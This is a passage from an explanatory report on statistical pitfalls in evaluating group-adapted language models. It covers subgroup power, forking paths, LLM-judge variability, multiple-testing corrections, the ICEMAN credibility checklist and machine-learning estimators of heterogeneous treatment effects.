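Low power also means that a non-significant interaction is weak evidence that an effect is the same across groups. In Song and Bachmann's simulation, one patient characteristic changed the treatment's effect, with odds ratios of 0.7 for patients without it and 0.56 for those with it. A single trial of 800 patients detected this difference about 10% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time took 18 trials with 14,400 patients in total. An evaluator who finds "no significant differences between groups" in a few hundred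 ratings has not shown that the model serves every group equally.

### Why significant differences are usually too large

With 784 raters in two equal groups, the interaction's standard error is about 3.6 points. If the true interaction is 2.5 points, the study has a 10% chance of detecting it. An estimate has to reach 7 points to be significant, so any significant estimate in the right direction is at least 2.8 times the true interaction. Gelman simulated a million studies with this power, and the significant estimates averaged more than three times the true effect. The same exaggeration here would produce an average significant estimate of nearly 9 points.

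The exaggeration comes from looking only at significant results, and better analysis of the same data won't remove it as long as people keep doing that. The exaggeration is largest for small groups because their estimates are noisiest. If an evaluator ranks groups by estimated gain, small groups will tend to fill both ends of the list even if every group's true gain is the same.

Follow-up studies sized from exaggerated estimates are also too small. Bath and colleagues note that if the first result only just reached significance, a second study of the same size has about a 50% chance of confirming it. That figure assumes the first estimate was correct, and the chance is lower if selection inflated the estimate.

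The problem is worse when a disappointing main result leads researchers to look at subgroups. Tanniou, van der Tweel and Roes (2013), in *Level of evidence for promising subgroup findings in a negative trial*, simulated this situation and found a substantial rise in false positives, especially from small subgroups. A p-value below 0.001 in the subgroup was better evidence, but a result that strong is unlikely when the whole trial has failed. Repeating the finding in a new trial brought the error rate back near its intended level.

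### Forking paths

Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that a p-value can be too small even when researchers ran only one test, which is often their truthful reply when accused of running too many. A p-value is defined over all the datasets that chance might have produced, so it depends on how the researchers would have analyzed the ones they didn't observe. If they would have chosen a different analysis for different data, the reported p-value is too small.

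Suppose an evaluator plots the gains for four groups and tests only the one that stands out from zero. If adaptation does nothing and the groups are independent, the chance of a significant result is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 19%, the same as if the evaluator had tested all four.

Usually the choice is harder to see because each step looks like common sense. Gelman and Loken imagine a study of whether Democrats do better on a math problem about health care and Republicans on one about the military. If the pattern appears only among men, the researchers can say that men are more ideological, and if it appears only among women, that women are more sensitive to context. The researchers also have to turn a seven-point scale of party identification into two parties and decide what to do with independents. All of these analyses fit the original hypothesis, so having it in advance doesn't determine which test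 they run.

Two studies of women's menstrual cycles, published in the same journal in the same year, defined their comparisons differently. One compared days 6–14 with all other days and reported an effect among women in general. The other compared days 7–14 with days 17–25 and reported opposite effects in single and married women. Either team could have used the other's rules and considered them standard.

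Critics can fairly object to judging researchers by analyses they never ran. Gelman and Loken accept that this sounds paradoxical, but say that anyone who reports a p-value has already agreed to be judged on hypothetical data. They don't accuse the researchers of cheating, and they allow that the researchers' claims may be true. They think multiplicity would matter much less with large effects, large samples and accurate measurements. Subgroup comparisons of language models rarely have all three.

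### Choices open to an alignment evaluator

Someone testing a group-adaptive model has at least as much freedom as a psychologist, and can rerun most analyses in an afternoon.

| Choice | Options an evaluator could defend |
|---|---|
| Group boundaries | Three age bands or five; independents as their own group, assigned to the nearer party, or left out |
| Prompt template | One line about the group or a paragraph; answer options in ascending or descending order |
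| Judge model | Any of several models, with or without written reasoning, told to put helpfulness or accuracy first |
| Metric | Average rating, win rate with or without ties, or match with the group's most common answer |
| Random seed | Which training run to test, and which of several sampled responses to score |
| Exclusions | Raters who answered too fast, responses the software could not read, groups below a minimum size |

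Three sets of boundaries, four templates, two judges, three metrics, five seeds and two exclusion rules already give 720 possible analyses.

Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts twice with identical settings, including a temperature of zero to limit randomness in the judge. The overall score moved by about one point between runs, but the outcome (a win, a loss or a tie) changed on 21.2% of prompts. The changes went in both directions and mostly canceled out over 500 prompts, but they cancel less in a small group. If the changes are independent, a score based on 20 prompts will move about five times as much as one based on 500.

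Yorke also asked the judge for a verdict without reasoning and dropped some other instructions. This changed 41.6% of outcomes and lowered the score by 4 points. Most of the changed outcomes became ties, so the score could change again depending on how an evaluator counts ties.

Evidence on how much prompt wording affects results is mixed. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), rewording the judge's prompt reversed the preferred answer in 5 of 20 cases, a sample too small to give a reliable rate. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) found that, on questions with known answers, using 12 different prompt templates made little difference to how often human annotators marked a model correct. That is reassuring for factual tests, but it may not apply to questions about values, which have no answer key.

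Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested questions of that type. They gave five models 180 survey questions and reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for an option's number instead of its text. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the standard deviation across the 15 countries in the survey. A model could therefore seem to match one country better than another because of the order of the options. Khan and colleagues also re-examined a published finding that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries more than in others. When they added a neutral option, the model chose it every time.

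Random seeds may matter less. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) reports only small variation across five seeds, though using a second judge reversed the ranking of two models.

These studies measure changes in scores, while *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measures changes in conclusions. The researchers had 18 language models label texts for 37 social science tasks and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They compared each conclusion with the one that human labels supported. The best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time and small models about half the time. Most errors by honest users were failures to detect real effects. But a user who searched through the models and prompts could get a false positive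 for 94.4% of the hypotheses that had no effect by human labels, and could reverse the direction of 68.3% of the true differences.

Some of the results counted as errors may be correct, because a hypothesis that just missed significance with human labels could still be true. The error rate was highest near the significance threshold, at nearly 70%. Better models had a lower risk of error, but accuracy accounted for only 8% of the explained variation in that risk. Subgroup effects tend to be small and close to the threshold, where the risk is highest.

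Evaluators who replace people with simulated respondents have more analytic choices to make. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) used 66 alternative setups to repeat part of a well-known study. The correlation between the simulated and human patterns ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, depending on the setup.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses, exclusions and analysis before collecting any data. It prevents the forking paths problem because researchers can't fit their plan to results they don't have yet. Khan et al. and Baumann et al. both recommend it for research with language models.

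If a model has already been released, a researcher can run the whole study on it privately and then preregister the version that worked. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes preregistering the study and running it on the next suitable model to be released. The plan has to specify the prompts, the settings, how unreadable answers will be handled and which future models qualify. In the period studied, the average wait would have been about two weeks.

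They tried this on two tasks with no true effect. One asked models to find AI-written text among peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. The other asked models which of two days' food diaries had fewer calories, and the second day had fewer about half the time. When one of their 11 setups produced a false effect on one model, it did not produce one on the next model in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries.

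The diary task had a lenient threshold of 53 answers out of 100, which a fair coin would reach 31% of the time. The 12 false effects that carried over are therefore about what chance would produce. This suggests the protocol removed most of the advantage of searching, but a confirmatory study would still need a stricter threshold.

Human ratings avoid the loophole if the evaluator recruits new raters after publishing the plan.

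### Correcting the p-values

Even a preregistered study may need many tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. This limits the chance of any false positive to the original level, however the tests are correlated, because the chance that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their separate chances. For 91 tests the threshold is 0.05/91, or 0.00055, and keeping 80% power at that threshold requires more than twice as many raters as a single test at 0.05.

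Holm's method gives the same guarantee as the Bonferroni correction and never finds fewer effects. It sorts the p-values from the k tests from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/k, the next with 0.05/(k − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. For k tests, it compares the i-th smallest p-value with a threshold of 0.05 × i/k. It finds the largest p-value at or below its threshold and counts that result, and every result with a smaller p-value, as significant. The guarantee holds for independent tests and many positively correlated ones. The table applies these thresholds to six invented groups.

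| Group | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.004 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| B | 0.0095 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| C | 0.020 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| D | 0.030 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| E | 0.045 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| F | 0.300 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Without correction, five groups show an effect. Benjamini–Hochberg keeps A to D, Holm keeps A and B, and Bonferroni keeps only A. A developer choosing groups for further study can tolerate a few false positives and might use Benjamini–Hochberg. A developer who plans to announce that a particular group benefits should use Holm.

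Correcting for the number of subgroups tested would have prevented some of medicine's failures. In the stroke trials of surgery, glyceryl trinitrate and nerinetide, none of the promising interactions would have met the Bonferroni threshold: surgery had a p-value of 0.020 against a threshold of 0.0042 (12 subgroups), glyceryl trinitrate 0.031 against 0.0033 (15 subgroups), and nerinetide 0.033 against 0.0045 (11 subgroups). But the surgery finding may have been real, and Bath and colleagues report a trend toward testing interactions at 0.10 because the tests have so little power.

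Shuffling the group labels often misses fewer real differences than a Bonferroni correction when outcomes are correlated. The evaluator keeps each person's ratings together, reassigns the group labels at random, repeats the entire analysis and records the largest difference relative to its standard error. If 30 of 1,000 shuffles produce a value at least as large as the largest in the real data, the p-value is about 0.03, which already accounts for every group and outcome in the search. To test the training as well as the ratings, the evaluator would have to shuffle the labels before training and train new models for each shuffle, which takes a lot of compute.

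Khan and colleagues used 10,000 shuffles to test whether changes in format affected how models rated job applicants' cover letters. They ran 24 separate tests without combining them, but 11 had p-values below 0.001 and would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction.

### Shrinking the estimates

Correction makes it harder to call an estimate significant but leaves the estimate where it was. A multilevel model, which analyzes all the groups together, moves each group's estimate toward the overall average. Statisticians call this partial pooling. In its simplest form,

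pooled estimate = average + w × (group's own estimate − average)

w = τ²/(τ² + s²)

where τ is the standard deviation of the true gains across groups and s is the standard error of the group's own estimate.

Suppose the average gain is 5 points and τ is 2. A small group shows a gain of 15 with a standard error of 5, so w is 0.14 and its pooled estimate is 6.4. A large group shows a gain of 9 with a standard error of 1, so w is 0.8 and its pooled estimate is 8.2. The large group therefore probably benefits more, even though its observed gain was smaller.

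Statisticians disagree about whether this makes correction unnecessary. Gelman appears to have argued both sides. *In one of life's horrible ironies* (Gelman, 2014) pairs the forking paths paper with "Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons", his 2012 paper with Jennifer Hill and Masanao Yajima. *Gelman recognizes his error-statistical (Bayesian) foundations* (2014), a reply on a blog about error statistics, took the pair as a concession to the view that evidence depends on how often a method would mislead.

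The two papers are easier to reconcile than that suggests. People who favor shrinkage doubt that any group's effect differs from the average by exactly zero, so they care more about getting the size and direction of the difference roughly right. Partial pooling does this well if the model includes every comparison the analyst might have reported. It can't correct for comparisons the analyst left out after looking at the data, which is the problem in the forking paths paper.

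People who favor correction want a limit on false claims that doesn't depend on assumptions about how the true effects vary. If most groups gain about 5 points and one small minority group is truly harmed, a standard multilevel model will pull that group's estimate toward 5 and may hide the harm. Shrinkage is still usually the better guide for deciding which model to offer. But a claim that one group benefits more than the others should also survive correction, and a small group with signs of harm needs more data before anyone trusts its pooled estimate.

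Song and Bachmann object to another part of the usual advice, that trials should test only a few subgroups. They would prefer every trial to report results for the same subgroups so that these can be pooled across trials, since testing age in ten trials still addresses one question. They applied this approach to beta blockers, which reduced deaths among heart failure patients with a normal heart rhythm but not among those with atrial fibrillation. A pooled analysis of ten trials reported this difference in 2014, but five trials with 5,180 patients would have been enough to detect it by 1999. Because they chose a difference that was already known, the example shows that pooling can detect such differences but not how often it will. Studies of adapted models could do the same with age or political leaning if they all published results for every group in a common format.

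## How medicine rates the credibility of a subgroup effect

Researchers rarely retest a subgroup claim, so doctors usually have to judge it from the trial that produced it. Methodologists have written checklists for this since the early 1990s. ICEMAN is the most carefully developed, and Sherry and colleagues used it to rate claims from cancer trials. With some changes, its questions also suit claims that an adapted model helps one group of users more than others.

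### The checklists before ICEMAN

Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues (2020), in *Development of the Instrument to assess the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses*, found 30 earlier sets of 3 to 21 criteria each. The criteria differed from set to set, and some were vaguely worded. For example, a rater might have to decide whether researchers had tested only a small number of characteristics, without guidance on what counts as small. None of the developers had tested their criteria with users before publishing them.

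The sets of criteria also gave little help in reaching an overall judgment of credibility. *Subgroup Analysis in Pulmonary Hypertension-Specific Therapy Clinical Trials*, a review that applied Sun and colleagues' ten criteria, acknowledges that they were not designed to produce a score, so its conclusions were partly subjective.

Schandelmaier (2019), in *Evaluating the Credibility of Effect Modification Claims in Randomized Controlled Trials*, describes using an 11-item checklist in a review of an ultrasound device for healing broken bones. Trials with a high risk of bias showed faster healing, while more careful trials showed essentially no effect. The difference appeared credible under the checklist, and a guideline panel then relied on the careful trials alone and recommended strongly against the device. The criteria were useful, but some overlapped, others didn't apply, and the checklist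 had no rule for combining the answers.

For *An approach to addressing subpopulation considerations in systematic reviews* (2017), Whitlock, Eder and colleagues checked ten prominent medical guideline and standards groups. Only GRADE, which develops methods for rating medical evidence, explained how to assess the credibility of a subgroup analysis.

### How the developers built ICEMAN

Schandelmaier and colleagues collected 36 criteria from 150 publications. A group of 15 methodologists then scored the importance of each criterion and discussed them by video. The group kept 20 criteria, made 8 optional and dropped 8. It later merged some of the 20. The group wanted questions whose answers differ from claim to claim, because a question that every claim passes can't separate good claims from bad ones.

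Next, 17 potential users (seven authors of systematic reviews, five authors of trials and five journal editors) each applied a draft to a published claim. The developers interviewed each user immediately afterward, revised the draft three times during testing, and stopped recruiting when new users found no further major problems.

### The five questions for randomized trials

A rater using the manual *Instrument for the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses (ICEMAN)* by Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues (2020) first specifies one outcome, one characteristic (such as age) and one scale for measuring the effect. The scale matters because a treatment that cuts everyone's risk by the same proportion still prevents more cases among high-risk people.

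The treatment must not be able to change the characteristic that defines the subgroup. In a trial of intensive insulin treatment, patients who spent less than three days in intensive care seemed to do worse on the treatment, and those who stayed longer seemed to do better. But the treatment shortened stays, so untreated patients had to be healthier than treated ones to leave within three days. This meant the short-stay patients in the two arms were not comparable.

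Each of the five core questions has four possible answers, two that lower credibility and two that raise it. Missing information lowers it.

Raters first ask whether the researchers correctly predicted which group would benefit more. The best answer requires a protocol, written beforehand, that states this prediction. A plan that says only that the effect may vary with age is probably not much better than no hypothesis. A wrong prediction gets the worst answer. In one trial, researchers expected the drug vasopressin to help most in severe septic shock, but it appeared to help most in milder cases. Sherry and colleagues rated 101 claims and found that only seven had definitely or probably come with a correct prediction.

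Prior evidence counts most when a related trial has already found a significant difference in the same direction. For example, a trial of low-carbohydrate and low-fat diets found that the better diet depended on how much insulin a person secreted (p = 0.01), and an earlier trial had found the same (p = 0.02). Weak animal studies count as little or no support, and earlier trials that found the opposite receive the lowest rating.

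Raters judge the interaction test by its p-value, with thresholds at 0.05, 0.01 and 0.005. A p-value above 0.05 gets the worst answer, and one of 0.005 or below gets the best. If there is no test and the rater can't calculate one, the claim gets the second-worst answer. Raters use the reported p-value whether or not the researchers corrected it for multiple tests, because a separate question covers the number of tests.

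A study gets the best rating on that question if it has a protocol and either corrects for multiple testing or tests no more than three characteristics. Testing 4 to 10 without a correction lowers credibility, and testing more than 10 lowers it further. In one trial of surgery on narrowed neck arteries, researchers tested more than 20 characteristics and concluded that the operation helped less in patients on low-dose aspirin. A later trial randomized the aspirin dose and found the opposite.

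Finally, if the characteristic is continuous, such as age, raters check for arbitrary cut points. Using the full range of values is best, and cut points fixed in advance are acceptable. Raters give the lowest score when researchers search for the most favorable cut point. In a breast cancer trial of everolimus, for example, the investigators divided patients at the 75th percentile of a genetic score because that produced the largest difference.

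### From five answers to one rating

The rater marks overall credibility on a line with four regions: very low (less than a 25% chance that the difference is real), low (25–50%), moderate (50–75%) and high (over 75%). Doctors should apply the trial's overall effect to everyone if the rating is low or very low, and use each group's own estimate if it is moderate or high.

The overall rating depends most on the worst answers. Two answers of "definitely no", or their equivalent, usually limit it to low, even if the other answers are good. One such answer, or two of "probably no", usually limits it to moderate. If all five answers lower credibility, the rating is very low, and if none does, it is very likely high. Schandelmaier and colleagues offer these thresholds as suggestions, not as a formula.

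Their worked example comes from CRASH-2, a trial of tranexamic acid in people with serious injuries. The drug, which slows the breakdown of blood clots, cut the risk of death from bleeding by 32% in patients treated within an hour of injury and by 21% in those treated between one and three hours after injury. In patients treated later than that, it seemed to raise the risk by 44%.

| Question | Answer | Reason |
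|---|---|---|
| Direction predicted? | Probably yes | The investigators said they had predicted it, but the protocol named only the subgroups |
| Prior evidence? | Little or none | The trial report cited what seemed to be expert opinion, with no earlier trial |
| Interaction test? | Chance unlikely | p < 0.0001 |
| Few characteristics tested? | Definitely no | The protocol named four, but for other outcomes, so this analysis was exploratory |
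| Arbitrary cut points avoided? | Definitely yes | Planned cut points and an analysis of time as a continuous variable gave consistent results |

The developers rated the claim's credibility as moderate. The optional sixth question, about other considerations, also supported the claim, because the benefit shrank steadily with delay and the difference remained after adjustment for other characteristics. The answer on the number of tests seems harsh, since the p-value would still be clearly significant after a Bonferroni correction for four characteristics, and the developers doubt that multiple testing explains the result. A moderate rating is still enough to act on, and a doctor who followed it would give the drug only in the first three hours.

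### Agreement between raters

There seems to be no published study of how often independent raters agree when they use ICEMAN. The developers were still planning one in 2020, and the project's page at the University of Basel, UNIverse's *Instrument to assess the Credibility of effect Modification ANalyses (ICEMAN)*, lists only the 2020 development paper. The cancer survey doesn't measure agreement either, since a single reviewer assessed its claims.

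Results for a similar checklist give a rough idea of how well ICEMAN raters would agree. In *Methodological Quality of Heart Failure Systematic Reviews and Meta-Analyses* (2026), reviewers using AMSTAR-2, which rates systematic reviews, agreed on 71.9% of 416 answers. Their kappa was 0.47 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed most on procedural questions and least on questions of judgment, one of which had a kappa of only 0.18. ICEMAN raters probably agree more about p-values than about the strength of prior evidence.

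Bad subgroup claims may be easy to agree on. Martínez-Puig, Báez-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic evaluation of subgroup analyses of inhaled treprostinil in pulmonary hypertension*, applied ICEMAN and two other checklists to five claims from one lung disease trial, and all five did very badly on all three. They also found a subgroup difference that the trial's investigators had not claimed, with an interaction p-value of 0.0009. They considered it moderately credible, but it rated as doubtful on one of the other checklists.

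Four of the five ICEMAN answers counted against that difference, compared with two for tranexamic acid, yet both were rated moderate. The raters also gave the worst answer on the number of tests, although the trial tested seven characteristics, which normally falls in the second-worst category under the manual. Two careful teams could easily rate a case like this differently.

### Objections to checklists

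The developers admit that the thresholds are arbitrary. They disagreed about the p-values in particular and compromised. They argue that explicit numbers make ratings more consistent, and that three thresholds are better than treating 0.05 as the line between true and false. The test users who commented on the thresholds liked that they were explicit.

It is also unclear whether highly rated claims are more often true. Checking this would require many replication attempts, and Schandelmaier and colleagues doubt there will ever be enough. They have asked users to send in their ratings so that someone can eventually compare them with later trials.

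Some methodologists prefer strict requirements to weighing answers. *How to report and discuss subgroup analyses in clinical practice guidelines?* (2025) recommends that guideline panels normally ignore a subgroup result unless the treatment worked overall, the characteristic was fixed before randomization and the interaction test showed a meaningful difference. The first requirement would have stopped most attempts to rescue failed stroke trials. But the procedure treats interaction p-values up to 0.15 as plausible, which is far more lenient than ICEMAN.

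ICEMAN is designed to make raters skeptical, because most of the subgroup differences researchers look for don't appear and few of those that do appear hold up. But a low rating doesn't show that a treatment works equally well for everyone. Schandelmaier found no published criteria for judging that kind of claim, and warned that someone wanting to hide a real difference could lower its rating by using poor methods or leaving out earlier evidence. An AI company that wants to offer everyone the same model could have an incentive to do this.

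The developers also limited ICEMAN to randomized trials and meta-analyses of them. *Interrelationship Between Baseline HbA1c, SGLT‐2 Inhibitor Use and Risk of Diabetic Ketoacidosis* (2026) applied it to observational studies too, and rated the credibility of the same difference as moderate in those studies but low in the randomized trials. Schandelmaier expects most non-randomized studies to deserve a low rating, because the people who get a treatment may differ from those who don't. The same problem arises if users choose whether to turn personalization on.

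### Rating claims about adapted models

The closest equivalent to a drug trial is a study that records each person's group first, then randomizes which model's responses they see, or in what order. If a company instead infers users' politics from their conversations with the adapted model, the model may affect which group each user is put in, just as insulin affected who had a short stay.

| ICEMAN question | A good answer in alignment | A poor answer |
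|---|---|---|
| Direction predicted? | A dated plan predicts that a model adapted to older users will beat the pooled model by more among older people than among younger ones, and explains why | The plan says that results may vary by age |
| Prior evidence? | Another study, with different raters and prompts, found the same difference | Surveys show that age groups hold different opinions |
| Interaction test? | A test of the difference between the groups' gains gives p ≤ 0.005 and allows for variation across both raters and prompts | The gain is significant in one group but not in another |
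| Few tests? | The plan names one outcome and at most three characteristics, or the analysis corrects for every test | The evaluator tries 13 groups and seven outcomes without correction |
| Cut points? | The analysis uses age in years | The evaluator chooses age bands after seeing the ratings |

The question about direction should be stricter for personalized alignment. Anyone who trains a model for a group expects the group to like it, so nearly every claim would pass. A prediction about which groups will gain most, or on which topics, is more likely to be wrong and therefore more informative.

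ICEMAN counts tests by characteristic, such as sex, rather than by group, such as women, so Zhao and colleagues' 13 groups would count as fewer than 13 tests. But 13 is the safer count, because each group got its own adapter and had its own chance of producing a false positive.

Group-adaptive training can't avoid cut points entirely, because someone has to decide whose data trains which model, but evaluators can still plot the gain against age in years. ICEMAN's question covers only continuous characteristics, but according to its manual, merging categories, such as countries into continents, can be just as arbitrary. Evaluators who merge religions or ethnic groups should also fix and justify their categories in advance.

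### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

Each group's adapted model is a different treatment, so a rater needs to fill in a separate ICEMAN form for each one. For example, one form would cover a comparison in which people of all ages rate both the model for older users (the treatment) and the pooled model (the control).

A high ICEMAN rating would show that a model meant for older people suits them better than it suits others, but not that older people should use it. Suppose the model scores 1 point below the pooled model among older people and 8 points below among younger people. The 7-point difference could be credible even though both groups score higher with the pooled model. By design, ICEMAN does not rate the size or importance of a difference, so evaluators have to check the targeting gain separately.

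Alignment studies also sample prompts as well as people, and a difference between groups may depend on which prompts the evaluator happened to choose. Suppose 500 older and 500 younger people rate both models on the same 20 prompts. Each person's average preference for the adapted model varies with a standard deviation of 25 points, and the gap between the two groups varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 8. The variance of the estimated gap is roughly

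2 × 25²/500 + 8²/20 = 2.5 + 3.2 = 5.7

If the observed gap is 4.5 points and the evaluator counts only variation between people, the standard error is 1.6 and p is about 0.004, which gets ICEMAN's best answer. If the evaluator also counts variation between prompts, the standard error is 2.4 and p is about 0.06, which gets the worst. Recruiting more raters would reduce only the error from variation between people, so the evaluator needs more prompts.

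Finally, alignment claims can be retested much faster than drug claims. A second drug trial can take years, so a lack of prior evidence is normal and partly excusable. An alignment evaluator can write new prompts and recruit new raters, so a claim that nobody has retested is harder to excuse. But fast tests also make it easy to keep testing until one succeeds, so a confirmation should count only if the developer preregistered it and reports every attempt. Confirmations also go out of date faster in alignment, because a developer may replace a base model within months, while a drug remains the same molecule for decades. A difference found with the old model is only indirect evidence about the new one.

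## Estimating who benefits with machine learning, and how the estimates held up

ICEMAN rates claims about one characteristic at a time, but every user has many. A 62-year-old may also be religious, well educated and new to chatbots, and any of these could affect how much an adapted model helps. Over the past decade or so, statisticians have developed methods that predict a treatment's effect from many characteristics at once. Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues (2017), in *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogenous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments*, argue that researchers who test only the subgroups they named in advance discard a lot of valuable information. They would let researchers search the data for differences in a disciplined way. Machine learning can easily find such differences, but it is much harder to tell whether they are real.

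### Why nobody can observe one person's effect

Suppose a study randomly assigns each participant to a generic model (the control) or a model adapted to older users (the treatment), then records one rating (the outcome). Each participant has two potential outcomes: Y(1), the rating they would give the adapted model, and Y(0), the rating they would give the generic one. The effect on that participant is Y(1) − Y(0), but the study records only one of the two ratings. Künzel, Sekhon and colleagues (2017), in *Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning*, call this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

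More participants would not solve this problem. Suppose half of each model's users rate it 50 and the other half rate it 70. The study would produce these data if each participant would have given both models the same rating, so that the adaptation changed no one's rating. It would also produce them if everyone who would give one model 50 would give the other 70, so that half of the participants gained 20 points and half lost 20.

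Researchers therefore estimate the conditional average treatment effect (CATE), which is the average effect among people who share given characteristics:

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

where E stands for an average and X for characteristics recorded before the study. If X is only group membership, the CATE for the targeted group is the group gain. If the control is a pooled model with equal training, it is the targeting gain. Künzel and colleagues show that the best estimate of the CATE is also the best estimate of an individual's effect, in the sense of having the smallest average squared error. The error that remains comes from differences between people with the same recorded characteristics, and no method can remove it without recording more about them.

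Alignment researchers have one advantage over doctors, because the same person can rate both models' answers to a prompt. The difference between the two ratings approximates an individual effect, but the first answer may influence how the person rates the second, and the same person might give different ratings tomorrow. Researchers cannot make this comparison for slower outcomes, since a student, for example, cannot go through the same school term twice, once with each model.

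### The S-, T- and X-learners

Meta-learners are procedures that use ordinary prediction methods, such as linear regression, to estimate the CATE. Many analysts use random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. In the formulas below, W is 1 for people who used the adapted model and 0 for people who used the generic one, and a hat marks an estimate.

The S-learner (S for "single") fits one model that predicts the rating from the person's characteristics and W. The analyst then asks for two predictions for the same person, changing only W:

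τ̂(x) = μ̂(x, 1) − μ̂(x, 0)

Because W is one input among many, a random forest may barely use it, which shrinks the estimated effects toward zero. This helps if adaptation does nothing for most people but hurts if it does have an effect.

The T-learner (T for "two") fits one model to the people who used the adapted model and another to the people who used the generic one:

τ̂(x) = μ̂₁(x) − μ̂₀(x)

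If a model fitted to treated people predicts a rating of 66 for 62-year-olds and a model fitted to untreated people predicts 60, the estimated effect at that age is 6 points. This method's weakness is that the two models make different errors, and subtracting their predictions makes those errors look like differences in the effect. *Optimal Doubly Robust Estimation of Heterogeneous Causal Effects* (Kennedy, 2020) gives a simulated example in which the treatment does nothing. The outcome follows the same jagged curve with and without treatment, but 90% of the people at one end of the range get the treatment and only 10% at the other. Each model therefore has little data at one end, and the two fitted curves are wrong in different places. Their difference is a complicated curve when it should be zero everywhere.

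Künzel and colleagues introduced the X-learner, which has three stages.

1. The analyst fits μ̂₁ and μ̂₀, as in the T-learner.
2. The analyst fills in each person's missing rating with a prediction. For someone who used the adapted model, the imputed effect is Y − μ̂₀(X), and for someone who used the generic model it is μ̂₁(X) − Y. A 62-year-old who rated the adapted model 70 therefore has an imputed effect of 70 − 60 = 10. The analyst then fits one model to the imputed effects of each set of people, which gives two estimates of the CATE, τ̂₁ and τ̂₀.
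3. The final estimate is a weighted average, g(x)τ̂₀(x) + (1 − g(x))τ̂₁(x), where g is usually the chance of being assigned the adapted model.

The weights matter when one set of people is much larger than the other. If thousands of people have rated the generic model and only a few hundred have rated the adapted one, μ̂₀ is more accurate than μ̂₁. The imputed effects that rely on μ̂₀ are then more accurate too, and a small g gives them most of the weight.

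In Künzel and colleagues' simulations, each learner was the best in some situations. They also reanalyzed an experiment in which 38,218 American voters got a letter promising to tell their neighbors whether they had voted, and 191,243 got no letter. The letter raised turnout by 8.1 percentage points on average. With this many people and only seven characteristics, the choice of learner hardly mattered, and the S- and T-learners' estimates had a correlation of 0.99. In smaller simulated samples based on the same experiment, the X-learner did best and the T-learner worst. *Dirichlet-Tree Allocation Priors for Bayesian Causal Forests* (2026) cited several simulation studies in favor of the X-learner and a related method, the R-learner.

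### The DR-learner, with one case worked by hand

The DR-learner (DR for "doubly robust") starts with the T-learner's estimate and corrects it using the error in each person's predicted rating. The result is a number for each person called a pseudo-outcome:

φ = μ̂₁(X) − μ̂₀(X) + [(W − π) / (π(1 − π))] × (Y − μ̂_W(X))

Here π is the chance of being assigned the adapted model, and μ̂_W(X) is the predicted rating for the model the person actually used.

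Take the 62-year-old who rated the adapted model 70, in a study that assigned models by coin toss, so π is 0.5. The predictions are 66 for the adapted model and 60 for the generic one. The fraction in brackets is (1 − 0.5)/(0.5 × 0.5) = 2, and the pseudo-outcome is

φ = 66 − 60 + 2 × (70 − 66) = 14

For a 62-year-old who used the generic model and rated it 63, the fraction is −2 and the pseudo-outcome is 6 − 2 × 3 = 0.

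Neither number is a sensible estimate of that person's own effect. If ratings vary around their predicted values with a standard deviation of 25 points, pseudo-outcomes vary with a standard deviation of about 50. *WATCH* (2024), a workflow for drug trials, describes them as a noisy version of the CATE. But they average out to the right answer. Suppose 62-year-olds would give the adapted model 70 on average, rather than the predicted 66, and the prediction of 60 for the generic model is correct. The pseudo-outcomes then average 6 + 2 × 4 = 14 among people who used the adapted model and 6 among people who used the generic one. The overall average is 10, the true effect (70 − 60), whereas the T-learner would have estimated 6.

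In the last step, the analyst fits a model that predicts the pseudo-outcomes from people's characteristics, and its predictions are the estimated CATE. The method is doubly robust, meaning it works if either the predicted ratings or the assignment chances are right. In a randomized study the assignment chances are known, so the second condition always holds. If users chose their own model, the analyst would have to estimate the chances and could easily miss the reasons for users' choices.

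The analyst should not fit the first models and compute pseudo-outcomes on the same people, because a flexible model can partly memorize the ratings it was fitted to. *Causal machine learning for heterogeneous treatment effects* (2024) therefore splits the data into, for example, ten parts and computes the pseudo-outcomes in each part with models fitted to the other nine. In Kennedy's example with no true effect, doubly robust estimates had roughly one hundredth of the squared bias of estimates made by subtracting the two curves.

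### Honest causal forests

A causal forest looks for groups with different effects directly. It consists of causal trees, which an algorithm grows in the following way.

1. It draws a random subsample of participants and divides them in two by some characteristic, such as being over or under 47, choosing the split that makes the effect differ most between the two sides.
2. It divides each side again in the same way until the groups are small. The final groups are called leaves.
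3. In each leaf, it estimates the effect as the average rating of the adapted model minus the average rating of the generic one.
4. It repeats this for many subsamples. The estimate for a new person is the average, over all the trees, of the effect in the leaf where that person belongs.

The first step searches many subgroups and keeps the ones that look most different, so it can pick out differences that arose by chance, as data dredging does in medical research. Honest trees address this by using each participant's rating either to choose the splits or to estimate the effects in the leaves, but never both. If a split separated people by luck, the ratings used for estimation will usually show little difference between the groups.

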